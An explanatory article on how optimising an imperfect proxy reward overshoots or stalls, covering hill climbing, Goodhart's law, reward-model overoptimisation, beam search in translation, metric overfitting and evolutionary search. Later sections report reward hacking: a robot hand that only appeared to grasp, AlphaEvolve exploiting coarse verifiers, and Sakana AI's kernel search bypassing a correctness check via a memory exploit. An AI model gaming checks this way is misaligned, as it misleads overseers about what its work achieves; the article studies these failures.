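# How optimising an imperfect reward overshoots or stalls

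## Climbing an imperfect score: peaks, plateaus and shoulders

Optimisation is the search for the option that scores highest on some measure, whether that option is a timetable, a translation, or a setting for the billions of numbers inside a neural network. Often the measure is a stand-in for something harder to observe. Developers of language models cannot have a person judge every answer during training, so they train a second network, a reward model, on comparisons between pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. The number it gives each new answer is a proxy reward, a measurable score that the optimiser tries to increase in place of the true reward, which is the quantity people want to be high.

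An optimiser that climbs a proxy reward can overshoot or stall. It overshoots when it continues past the turning point, the amount of optimisation at which true reward is highest, so that proxy reward keeps rising while true reward falls. It stalls when it makes little or no progress for a long time although better outputs exist.

### Hill climbing and where it stops

Both failures are easiest to follow in hill climbing, one of the simplest search methods. The climber starts from some candidate, moves to a better neighbour, and repeats until no neighbour is better. Barto, in *Learning as Hillclimbing in Weight Space*, breaks the method into three parts: a set of candidates, an objective function f that gives each candidate x a score f(x), and a neighbourhood function N(x) that lists the candidates one simple change away from x. Steepest ascent is the version that always picks the best neighbour.

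If height stands for score, the candidates form a landscape. A global maximum is a point x with f(x) ≥ f(y) for every candidate y. A local maximum scores higher than everything in N(x) but is not the best overall, and a climber that reaches one stops there. A plateau is a region where the score is the same or nearly the same. Some plateaus have no way up from any edge, while others, called shoulders, lead to higher ground if the climber keeps going far enough. A climber in the middle of a plateau can't tell which kind it is on, because every neighbour has the same score.

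Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (fourth edition) gives figures for how often a climber gets stuck on the eight-queens puzzle. The task is to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The climber starts with one queen at random in each column, and a move shifts one queen within its column, so each board has 8 × 7 = 56 neighbours out of about 17 million boards in all. The score is the number of attacking pairs, which the climber tries to reduce to zero. Steepest ascent solves 14% of random starts, in four steps on average, and gets stuck on the other 86% after an average of three. If the climber may also move sideways, to a board with an equal score, up to 100 times in a row, the success rate rises to 94%, but each success then takes about 21 steps and each failure 64. Weld (2019) gives the same numbers in *Local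 Search*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides.

More than nine in ten of the strict climber's stalls were therefore on shoulders, since about 80 of every 86 boards on which it halted had level ground that led to a solution. Another remedy is to start again from a fresh random board after each failure, which takes about seven attempts and 22 steps in total, roughly as many steps as climbing with sideways moves. Simulated annealing instead accepts some downhill moves, often at first and then more and more rarely. If it reduces them slowly enough, the probability that it finds the global maximum approaches 1.

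Eight queens is a favourable case because its shoulders are short. Barto thinks plateaus are probably a more serious weakness of hill climbing than local maxima, since the method needs a slope to follow. His example is a search through all possible lists of cooking instructions, scored by taste. Almost every random recipe is inedible, so almost every neighbour of a bad recipe is equally bad, and the scores rarely show which change would help.

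### Eleven positions with two scores

In eight queens, the score reaches zero exactly when the puzzle is solved, so anything that helps the climber improve its score is a gain. With a proxy score, it may not be. As an example, suppose a climber moves along a row of eleven positions. Each position has a proxy score, which guides the climber's moves, and a true score, which does not affect them.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
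|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| True score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

A climber starts at position 0, moves one place at a time and accepts only improvements. It stalls at position 2, which is on a shoulder, because position 3 has the same score. Its true score there is 3.

If the climber can also move to a neighbour with an equal proxy score, it walks through positions 3 and 4, climbs to 5 and then 6, and stops, since the neighbours of position 6 have proxy scores of only 4 and 5. Position 6 is a local maximum of the proxy, well below the score of 9 at position 10. It also has the highest true score in the row, 5.

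If the climber can both cross level ground and jump two places, it moves from position 6 to 8 and then to 10. The proxy score rises from 6 to 7 to 9, while the true score falls from 5 to 3 to 0. Jumping two places has this effect only when level moves are also allowed. Without them, a steepest-ascent climber would still stop at position 2, because positions 3 and 4 both score 3.

So a stall can lower the true score or protect it. Stopping at position 2 loses two points of true score, while stopping at position 6 avoids a loss of five. Someone who watched only the proxy could not tell the two apart, since in both cases the proxy score rises and then stops short of its maximum. That person would probably treat both halts as faults, and the standard repairs, random restarts and simulated annealing, would then do harm. If the second climber, which crosses level ground in single steps, restarts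 from five random positions and keeps the result with the highest proxy score, it has a 90% chance of ending at position 10, because any start from position 7 to position 10 leads there. Simulated annealing with a slow enough schedule also ends at position 10, by design.

Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry on a reference site that covers AI alignment, gives a similar shape as a hint that a proxy is dangerous. The proxy has many local peaks and the true optimum lies under one of them, but the proxy's highest peak is elsewhere and has little true value. Its example is a machine that maximises smiles as a proxy for happiness. Making people happy would produce more smiles than usual, so the true optimum scores well on the proxy, but covering everything in microscopic smiling faces would score vastly better.

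### Numerical overshoot

Engineers also use "overshoot" for a fault unrelated to imperfect proxies. In a continuous space, the climber has no finite list of neighbours to try, so it computes the gradient ∇f(x), which points in the direction of steepest increase, and moves from x to x + η∇f(x), where η sets the step size. Progress is slow if η is too small. Barto explains that too large a step can carry the climber over the peak to a point worse than the one it left.

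On the function f(x) = −x², a climber whose step size is too large overshoots the peak and ends up lower than it started. The peak is at 0, the slope at x is −2x, and each move is the step size times the slope. From x = 1, a step size of 0.25 takes the climber to 0.5, then to 0.25, and so on towards the peak. A step size of 1.25 takes it to −1.5 and then to 2.25, and the score drops from −1 to −2.25 to about −5.1.

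This is numerical overshoot. It involves only one score, which gets worse, so the fault is visible in the training log and a smaller step fixes it. When an optimiser overshoots the peak of the true score, the proxy keeps improving, so the log shows no problem. Smaller steps only make the optimiser pass the peak more slowly.

### Goodhart's law

What happens between positions 6 and 10 is an instance of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote of British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the true value plus random noise, so choosing the highest proxy also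 selects for lucky noise, and the winner turns out worse than its score. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, for instance because whoever built the proxy had seen only ordinary cases. In causal Goodhart, someone raises the proxy without affecting the goal, as when a teacher raises pupils' grades but the pupils learn no more than before. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own aims exploits the proxy. The usual example, possibly a legend, is that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

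*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses answer length to illustrate two forms of Goodhart's law. If longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, the model will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps, which is extremal Goodhart. If longer answers were better only because informative answers tend to be long, padding an answer raises its score without adding information, which is causal Goodhart.

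The distinction matters because plain noise cannot produce a turning point. If true reward X and noise Z are independent and normally distributed, each extra unit of proxy reward brings on average Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) units of true reward. True reward would therefore keep rising, but more slowly than the proxy, and half as fast if the variances are equal. Gao and colleagues saw true reward rise and then fall in their experiments at OpenAI, and therefore attributed the fall mainly to the extremal kind. The row of eleven positions fits that description too. Its two scores agree exactly from position 0 to position 5, so a tester who checked only those six would have called the proxy perfect.

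The argument requires the noise to be about the same size everywhere. Arbital gives a counterexample with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. All the estimates are unbiased, but the action with the highest estimate will be a losing one about nine times in ten. A search that doesn't list its options, such as gradient ascent, has the same problem because it also follows upward errors in the estimate.

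### Outputs, parameters and the shape of the landscape

When the climber in the row of eleven gained two-place jumps, position 6 changed from a local maximum into an ordinary point on a slope, even though no score had changed. Stadler's *Fitness Landscapes* defines a landscape as a map from a set of configurations to real numbers, together with some notion of which configurations are near or accessible from which. Jones (1995) put it as "one operator, one landscape", meaning that each kind of move in a search has its own landscape. The claim that a reward model has local maxima is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the optimiser can do in a single move.

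For language models there are two very different answers. Both start by treating the model being optimised as a policy, which is a set of probabilities over possible outputs or actions.

Discrete search works on the outputs. The simplest form, best-of-n, draws n outputs from a fixed policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It has no current position and no neighbours, so it cannot get stuck at a local maximum of the proxy. Suppose a policy produces each of the eleven positions with equal probability. The average true score of the output that best-of-n keeps falls from 2.6 at n = 1 to 0.7 at n = 10, and the peak at position 6 does not slow the fall. The policy limits best-of-n, because an output that the policy practically never produces will not turn up among the n draws.

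Gradient training changes the policy itself. Policy-gradient algorithms, in the account of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adjust the parameters of the policy to maximise its expected return. The quantity they climb is thus an average,

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y) r(y),

where θ stands for the model's parameters, π_θ(y) for the probability of output y, and r(y) for its proxy reward. In practice the training run samples some outputs, compares each with a baseline for what is typical, raises the probability of those that score above it and lowers that of the rest.

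A policy's average proxy score can rise steadily even when the scores of individual outputs dip along the way. Suppose a policy produces position 6 with probability 1 − p and position 10 with probability p. Its average proxy score is 6 + 3p and its average true score is 5 − 5p, so as p goes from 0 to 1, the proxy average rises steadily while the true average falls. The dip at position 7, which stopped the climber that took single steps, doesn't stop the policy, because it can move probability from one output to another without passing through the outputs in between.

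The average can also stall. While p is close to zero, position 10 hardly ever appears among the samples, so the slope with respect to the parameters is nearly flat even though the possible gain is large. In a real network, outputs share parameters, so a change that makes one answer more likely also shifts the probabilities of many others. Two-dimensional drawings of hills are a poor guide here. Russell and Norvig warn that spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions usually have at least a few directions that lead off a ridge or plateau. These directions help when optimising the true reward, but with a proxy, a direction that leads off a mediocre peak may equally lead past the turning point.

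### Measuring how far a policy has moved

To find a turning point, one needs a scale for the amount of optimisation. The number of samples makes sense for best-of-n and the number of training steps for policy gradient, but neither carries over to the other. The usual common scale is KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised policy π has moved from its starting policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over outputs y drawn from π, of log( π(y) / π₀(y) ).

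With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the two policies are the same. At 10 nats, the new policy's outputs are typically about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as probable as they were under the old one.

For best-of-n there is a formula that needs no measurement:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula follows from ranking all possible outputs by proxy reward, so that a draw from the starting policy amounts to a random number u spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the best outputs near 1. The chance that all n draws fall below u is uⁿ, so the best draw has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, where a single draw has density 1. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the best draw, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This gives about 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000, the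 largest n that Gao and colleagues used. Going from 5.9 to 10 nats therefore takes sixty times as many samples.

The calculation assumes that the same output does not come up twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound. In one of their examples, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, and best-of-n soon picks the better one almost every time. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. If no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. The formula is therefore usually close for long passages of text, which have tiny probabilities, but it can be far off for one-word answers.

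KL divergence also measures how far a policy has moved, not how much progress it has made on the reward. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without changing either score, and that a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal.

### A gold reward model in place of people

An experiment also needs the true reward, which is expensive to get from people. Plotting true reward against KL divergence takes a very large number of human judgements, and even more when the differences are small. Gao and colleagues avoided this by replacing the people with a network. They took an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters, called it the gold model, and treated its score as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They held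 back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. An optimiser then used only a proxy model's score, while the gold model scored the results at every stage at almost no cost.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used the same device in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion and were trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. For best-of-n they measured optimisation by the same formula, up to n = 8,192, or about 8 nats. They also made the gold model less consistent, as people are, by drawing its labels from the standard Bradley–Terry model. In that model, the probability that a judge prefers answer a to answer b is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b)), where r_a and r_b are the answers' scores. An answer with a one-point lead wins 73% of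 the time, and one with a two-point lead wins 88%. About a third of the labels drawn this way contradicted the gold model's own ranking.

Such an experiment measures the gap between the proxy and gold reward models, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to position itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. The human judges approved, so a gold model that matched their judgements would also give this behaviour a high score, and an optimiser could exploit the mistake without lowering the gold score. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models tend to resemble one another. If the proxy shares the gold model's errors, the experiment may understate how far true reward would fall if people were the judges.

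## Machine translation: when a more thorough search gives worse output

In the late 2010s, researchers found that neural translation systems often produced worse translations when they searched more thoroughly for the highest-scoring one. The proxy was the probability that the translation model itself gave to a sentence, not a learned reward trained to judge translations.

Developers trained these models on human translations to predict each word from the source sentence and the words already written. The probability of a whole translation y of a source sentence x is the product of those predictions,

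P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(end | x, y),

where the last factor is the probability of a marker that ends the sentence. The true objective was translation quality. Most studies measured it with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation. BLEU is crude, but the search did not use it, so it could show where probability and quality parted.

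### Beam search

No system can score every possible translation. With a vocabulary of 32,000 words, there are more possible translations of up to 20 words than atoms in the observable universe (Stahlberg and Byrne, *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, 2019). Translation systems therefore used beam search, which builds translations from left to right and keeps only a fixed number of them, called the beam width. At each step, it extends every unfinished translation with every possible next word, multiplies the translation's probability by that word's probability, and keeps only the most probable results. Finished translations stay on the list unchanged, and the search stops when the most probable entry is finished. Beam search with a beam width of one is called greedy search.

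Suppose a model translates the German sentence "Die Katze schläft". The table shows the most probable new candidates at each step. "(empty)" is the translation that ends before its first word.

| Step | New candidates | Beam of two keeps | Beam of three keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The 0.50, A 0.30, (empty) 0.12 | The, A | The, A, (empty) |
| 2 | The cat 0.20, The kitten 0.10, A cat 0.09 | The cat, The kitten | The cat, (empty), The kitten |
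| 3 | The cat sleeps 0.10, The cat is 0.08 | The cat sleeps, The cat is | (empty) is on top, so the search stops |
| 4 | The cat sleeps + end 0.09, The cat is sleeping 0.064 | The finished sentence is on top, so the search stops | |

The beam of two returns "The cat sleeps", with a probability of 0.09. It misses the most probable translation, the empty one at 0.12, because two unfinished translations were more probable at step 1. The beam of three keeps the empty translation and returns it once the others have dropped below 0.12.

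### The beam search curse

In older statistical systems, a wider beam usually improved both the model's score and the translation, with diminishing returns. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) tested whether this was true of neural systems, using the University of Edinburgh's 2016 models for eight language pairs. In almost every case, quality fell once the beam passed an optimal width, which ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. Quality fell mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations.

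*Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) gave the effect its name. The effect also appeared in the Transformer, the network design that later language models use. In an English–German test in *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, BLEU peaked at a beam width of 10, and wider beams produced translations that were too short.

### Exact search and the empty translation

Stahlberg and Byrne used a search method that is guaranteed to find the most probable translation. It first runs beam search and uses the probability of the result as a threshold. It then explores translations one branch at a time. Adding words can only lower a translation's probability, so the method abandons a branch as soon as its probability drops below the threshold. Whenever it completes a more probable translation, it raises the threshold to that translation's probability.

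In the cat example, the bar starts at 0.09. The method always tries the end marker first, so it immediately finds the empty translation and raises the bar to 0.12. "The cat" is above the bar at 0.20, so the method extends it by one more word, but "The cat sleeps" is too low at 0.10, and so are all the other branches. This pruning made exact search possible for all 2,169 sentences of an English–German test set, although the search was too slow for practical use.

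| Search | BLEU | Output length ÷ reference length | Most probable translation missed | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

The model's most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences. The same was true for 25.8% to 47.7% of sentences in three other models, with the lowest rate in the strongest model, a larger Transformer. Beam search often failed to find the most probable translation, and still missed it for 53.6% of sentences when the beam was widened from 10 to 100.

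Short outputs are more probable because each added word multiplies the translation's probability by a number below one. If every word has a probability of 0.8, a 20-word translation has a probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, which is less than that of an empty translation with 2%. A 40-word translation has only about 0.013%. This fits the finding that the most probable translation was empty for almost all source sentences longer than 40 tokens (words or pieces of words). Probability is also split among good translations, since "The cat sleeps" and "The cat is sleeping" are both correct, while there is only one empty translation.

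The beam of 10 never returned an empty translation, so it must have dropped the empty candidate when ten unfinished translations still scored higher. This search error protected the output, much as stopping at position 6 protected the climber in the row of eleven.

Forbidding empty translations did not solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required an output at least a quarter as long as the source, many of the results were still only 30% to 50% of the source length. But when they fixed the length to that of the beam-10 translation, exact search and beam search both scored 37.0 BLEU, and fixing it to the reference length gave 37.9. Both fixed-length results come from the 48% of sentences on which the slower constrained search finished in time. On those sentences, probability was a reasonable guide for choosing among translations of equal length, but not for choosing between short and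 long ones.

### Explanations and repairs

The usual repair was length normalisation, which divides a translation's log-probability by its length. In Koehn and Knowles's tests, it raised the best BLEU score in five of the eight language pairs and moved the optimal beam width to between 30 and 50, but quality still fell beyond that. Stahlberg and Byrne found that exact search with normalisation gave translations of about the right length and scored 36.4, against 27.2 without it. Beam search without normalisation still did slightly better, at 37.0, and they concluded that normalisation does not fix the underlying fault in the model. Their figures show that normalisation removed the overshoot on these sentences, since beams of 10 and 30 both scored 36.3, so the remaining gap came from the normalised score rather than from more thorough search.

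The reason the models gave short outputs so much probability is less settled. Murray and Chiang attribute it to word-by-word training, in which the model has to estimate at each position how much probability to leave for all the possible continuations. This is hard when many words are still to come. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) instead attributes the problem to noisy training data, in which some "translations" are copies of the source sentence. The model learns to give copying some probability, and once a copy has begun, each further copied word is easy to predict. In English–French output, the share of copies rose from 2.6% with greedy search to 3.5% with a beam of 20. Copying can explain part of the fall in BLEU but not the shorter outputs, because a copy is as long as its source.

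Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, asked what a narrow beam does right. They worked with surprisal, u = −log p, which is high for an improbable word. Greedy search, they proved, finds the exact maximum of

log P(y | x) − λ Σ (uₜ − uₜᵐⁱⁿ)²

as λ grows without limit, where uₜᵐⁱⁿ is the surprisal of the most probable word at step t. A similar result holds for wider beams. Beam search therefore maximises probability minus a penalty for surprising steps. Meister and colleagues connect this with a hypothesis from cognitive science, that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence.

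The simplest penalty they tested is the sum of the squared surprisals. The 20-word translation above has a log-probability of −4.5 and the empty one −3.9, so the empty one scores higher without a penalty. The squares add up to only 1.0 for the long translation, because its surprisal is spread over many words, but to 15.3 for the empty one, which has all its surprisal in a single step. With λ = 1, the totals are −5.5 for the long translation and −19.2 for the empty one, so the long translation scores much higher.

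On 1,000 English–French sentences, BLEU without a penalty fell from 36.4 at a beam width of 5 to 14.7 at a beam width of 500. With the better penalties, it stayed at about 36. The cognitive explanation has weaker support, because the two penalties that measure evenness most directly worked worst. Meister and colleagues also chose λ using validation data, so the penalised score contained information about quality that plain probability lacked.

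### Selecting with a learned quality metric

Many later systems draw a set of candidate translations and choose among them with a learned metric, a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. The proxy has thus become a learned reward after all. Some of these metrics need only the source and the translation, so a system can use them for best-of-n. Others compare a translation with a reference. For these, systems use minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which treats the candidates as references for one another and picks the h that maximises

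(1/M) Σ u(h, yⱼ),

where u is the metric and y₁ to y_M are the sampled references. Correct variants now support each other instead of splitting the probability, and an empty translation resembles none of them.

The outputs do overfit the metric. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, drew 128 candidate translations per sentence from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. Selecting among them with the metric MetricX cut MetricX's own estimate of errors from 1.58 to 0.66. Human raters marked errors in translations of 400 source passages for each of six language pairs. By their ratings, selection with a single metric was generally no better than greedy decoding and sometimes significantly worse. In one case, a seller says in Chinese that an item has not shipped yet, but two metrics selected a fluent translation that said it was out of stock.

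Earlier studies had found that people preferred translations selected by a metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came mostly from better fluency, which newer models already have. As a fix, they ranked the candidates by several metrics and picked the one with the best average rank. Raters judged the results significantly better than greedy output. Only one rater assessed each translation, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

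Metrics trained on similar data share errors, so checking the output with a different metric is not a safe test. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, found that selecting translations with the metric BLEURT also inflated scores from the related metric COMET. When they selected English–Chinese translations with COMET, its score rose from 87.2 to 88.4 while BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2. For the same reason, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that automatic rankings in the field's annual competition may favour systems that select translations with metrics, and left the official ranking to human evaluation.

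A translation with a lower BLEU score isn't necessarily worse, though, since a good paraphrase also shares fewer words with the reference. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) used the metric CometKiwi to select the best of up to 1,024 candidate translations. Averaged over six well-resourced language pairs, BLEU dipped slightly after 16 to 32 candidates. But between one candidate and 1,024, human ratings of English–Japanese output rose from 44.7 to 67.4 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 69.4 to 74.6 for a 72-billion-parameter model.

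For English–Icelandic, by contrast, neural metric scores kept rising with the number of candidates, while text overlap with the reference fell for every model except the largest. In one example, the first candidate was garbled Icelandic and scored 0.30, while the highest-scoring of 1,024 candidates scored 0.80 but was almost entirely in Chinese. The models wrote Icelandic badly and the metric failed to penalise the wrong language, so a larger sample made it more likely that an output in the wrong language would be selected.

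More computation is harmless if it makes the score less noisy without adding candidates. In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) kept 256 candidates and increased the number of sampled references from 4 to 256. When they selected translations with COMET, all six metrics they measured improved. The output still overfitted to COMET, scoring 8.0 points above the baseline on COMET but 0.5 below it on BLEU. To reduce overfitting, they keep only the dominant patterns in the table of pairwise scores, which works better for neural metrics than for word-overlap ones.

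Gradient-based training can exploit the same metrics more severely, because it changes what the model writes. Tan and colleagues compared their 7-billion-parameter model with one of the same size trained by a policy-gradient algorithm, with a larger version of CometKiwi as the reward. On English–Chinese, the trained model scored 78.0 on the separate metric XCOMET and 27.8 on BLEU. Their own model, using best-of-1,024, scored 79.1 on XCOMET and 35.4 on BLEU, and that BLEU score was about the same as for a single sample. In *Translation with Thought* (2026), a model trained on a semantic-similarity reward learned to write vague paraphrases and copy source words. Combining COMET with BLEU in the reward stopped this.

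Even the preference for short outputs has partly returned. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,759 pairs of translations that professional annotators had judged equal in quality. MetricX scored the shorter one higher in 56% of pairs translated from English and 52% of those into English, a much weaker bias than that of raw probability. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model used as a judge, tended to favour the longer one.

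Metrics also become less useful as translations improve. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) tested whether metrics could pick out the translation that people had rated best among eight from recent systems. The metrics succeeded 11% to 18% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which compared the translations two at a time, succeeded about 20% of the time for Chinese and 36% for Russian. Wu and colleagues used a language model judge of this kind for their 2026 competition entry, but it chose among only 16 candidates per passage, compared with the 1,024 at which the Icelandic output had turned into Chinese.

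## Evolutionary and prompt search: deceptive goals and flawed evaluators

Evolutionary search makes new candidates from earlier ones, whereas the searches in machine translation chose among the outputs of a fixed model. It gives each candidate in a population a score, called its fitness, and keeps the higher-scoring ones. It then produces the next generation by changing these survivors at random (mutation) or by combining two of them. It needs no gradient, so it works on anything a program can score, including robot controllers, computer code and written instructions.

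Evolutionary search can find rare combinations of changes with far fewer samples than best-of-n because it mutates the high-scoring candidates it has already found. Suppose a good solution needs two changes, each of which turns up once in a thousand mutations. Best-of-n has to draw both at once, which takes a million draws on average. If the first change alone raises the score, evolutionary search finds it after about a thousand candidates, keeps it, and finds the second after about a thousand more. If the first change alone lowers the score, selection tends to discard it, and evolutionary search loses most of its advantage.

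A population can still cross some gaps that stop a single climber. In the row of eleven positions, the dip at position 7 stops a climber that takes single steps. A population that keeps its higher-scoring half may retain a candidate at position 7 for a generation, and one of that candidate's offspring may land on position 8. Large mutations can also jump the gap. If one mutation in fifty moves two places instead of one, in either direction, 1% of the offspring of position 6 land on position 8. Among 200 offspring, the chance that at least one lands there is 87%. Crossing the dip in this row lowers the true score, which is highest at position 6.

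### A maze where getting closer leads to a dead end

Some gaps are too wide for either mechanism to cross. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze within a fixed time. The robot had six sensors for the distance to the nearest obstacle and four for the direction of the exit. The NEAT algorithm evolved a population of 250 networks, starting with small ones and gradually adding neurons and connections.

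In the first version of the experiment, a network's fitness was a constant minus the straight-line distance between the robot and the exit when time ran out. Both mazes had dead ends that led towards the exit, and in the harder one a robot had to pass through areas of much lower fitness to get out. Lehman and Stanley call such a problem deceptive, meaning a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows the score is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time.

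The second version rewarded novelty. The novelty of a robot that stopped at point x was its average distance from the k nearest stopping points of other robots,

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

where the points μ₁ to μ_k come from the current population and from an archive of earlier robots that were novel in their time. The distance to the exit does not enter this score, and the program checked it only to know when to stop. A robot that ends in the same dead end as dozens of others scores close to zero, so selection favours robots that end up somewhere else. A third version chose parents at random.

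| Maze | Closeness rewarded | Novelty rewarded | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Harder | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Harder, two walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tested |

In the easier maze, rewarding closeness took about 56,000 evaluations on average, and rewarding novelty took about 18,000. In the harder maze, rewarding closeness did no better than ignoring the score. The robots rewarded for closeness mostly finished around the dead ends, while those rewarded for novelty finished all over the maze.

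The last row of the table shows a limit of rewarding novelty. With two walls gone, a robot could leave the maze and earn novelty by stopping at a new spot in the open, without learning anything about walls, so novelty also became a poor proxy. Rewarding closeness did not solve the problem, because the difference between two and five successes in 100 is not statistically significant.

The result also depends on what counts as different behaviour. When Lehman and Stanley compared robots only by their distance from the exit, two robots on opposite sides of a wall could count as identical, and novelty search solved the harder maze in 11 of 40 runs. A crude description did far less damage if it distinguished distant places. When they divided the maze into 16 squares, the search needed about three times as many evaluations as usual but still found the exit.

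The experiments compared novelty with only one fitness function. Scoring robots by walking distance through the corridors would not have rewarded entering dead ends, although calculating that distance requires knowing the way out. Novelty is also easy to define in a maze. Lehman and Stanley found a similar advantage on a harder task, in which novelty search evolved two-legged robots that walked significantly further than those evolved to meet the objective directly, but they do not present the method as a cure-all.

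### Evaluators with loopholes

The closeness score was correctly highest at the exit, but it misled the search along the way. A flawed evaluator can do the opposite, guiding the search well at first but giving its highest score to something worthless.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose evolving programs behaved in ways they had not intended or exposed unnoticed bugs. One of the best-known cases dates from 1994, when Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures for speed over land. Some grew tall and fell over, which briefly made them fast. Sims then let each creature collapse to a stable position before measuring its speed, and evolution produced creatures that shuffled, hopped and crawled. The stricter test ended the exploit without stalling progress, because evolution could find better ways of moving.

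Later evolutionary searches use language models to mutate programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems, most of which ask for an object that is extreme in some respect, such as a dense packing. A language model rewrites some of the better programs in a population, and an evaluator runs each new program and scores the object it produces. The programs were usually search methods themselves, each with a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far.

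A single rewrite of a program can replace a whole method, a much larger change than adding one line to a graph. Georgiev and colleagues also suggest that no simple program generates many of the objects on which ordinary local search gets stuck, so a search through programs tends to avoid them. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of the problems and improved on several.

AlphaEvolve still stalled at times. One problem asks for cylinders that all touch one another. A score that counted contacts would be the same for a near miss as for a wide gap, and Georgiev and colleagues found that a score based on distances made the search faster and more successful. On another problem, which asks for the smallest set of points with a certain property, AlphaEvolve kept finding sets much larger than the best known. When the researchers told it what size was possible, it immediately found much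 smaller sets and eventually reached that size.

Georgiev and colleagues also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited loopholes in the set-up. One loophole was a verifier that tested a condition only at separate points, although it had to hold everywhere. For example, a verifier might check that a function is never negative by testing it at every multiple of 0.01. The function cos²(100πx) − 0.1 would pass because it equals 0.9 at each of those points, even though it equals −0.1 halfway between them. A finer grid would catch this function but still miss one that oscillates faster. Another loophole was an evaluation that relied on cheap, unreliable language models.

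A mathematical proof closes such gaps when one is available. For one family of point sets in three dimensions, a second AI system proved a formula for their size, and a third turned a proof into code for the proof checker Lean. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for the third system, and the mathematicians had to check it by hand. Checking every candidate by proof was therefore impractical, and the search still relied on numerical scores.

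### Faster code that did less work

Sakana AI used evolutionary search to speed up kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on graphics chips. In February 2025 it announced speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, a standard software library, but outside testers could not confirm them. The company then admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had in some cases avoided the correctness check (quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

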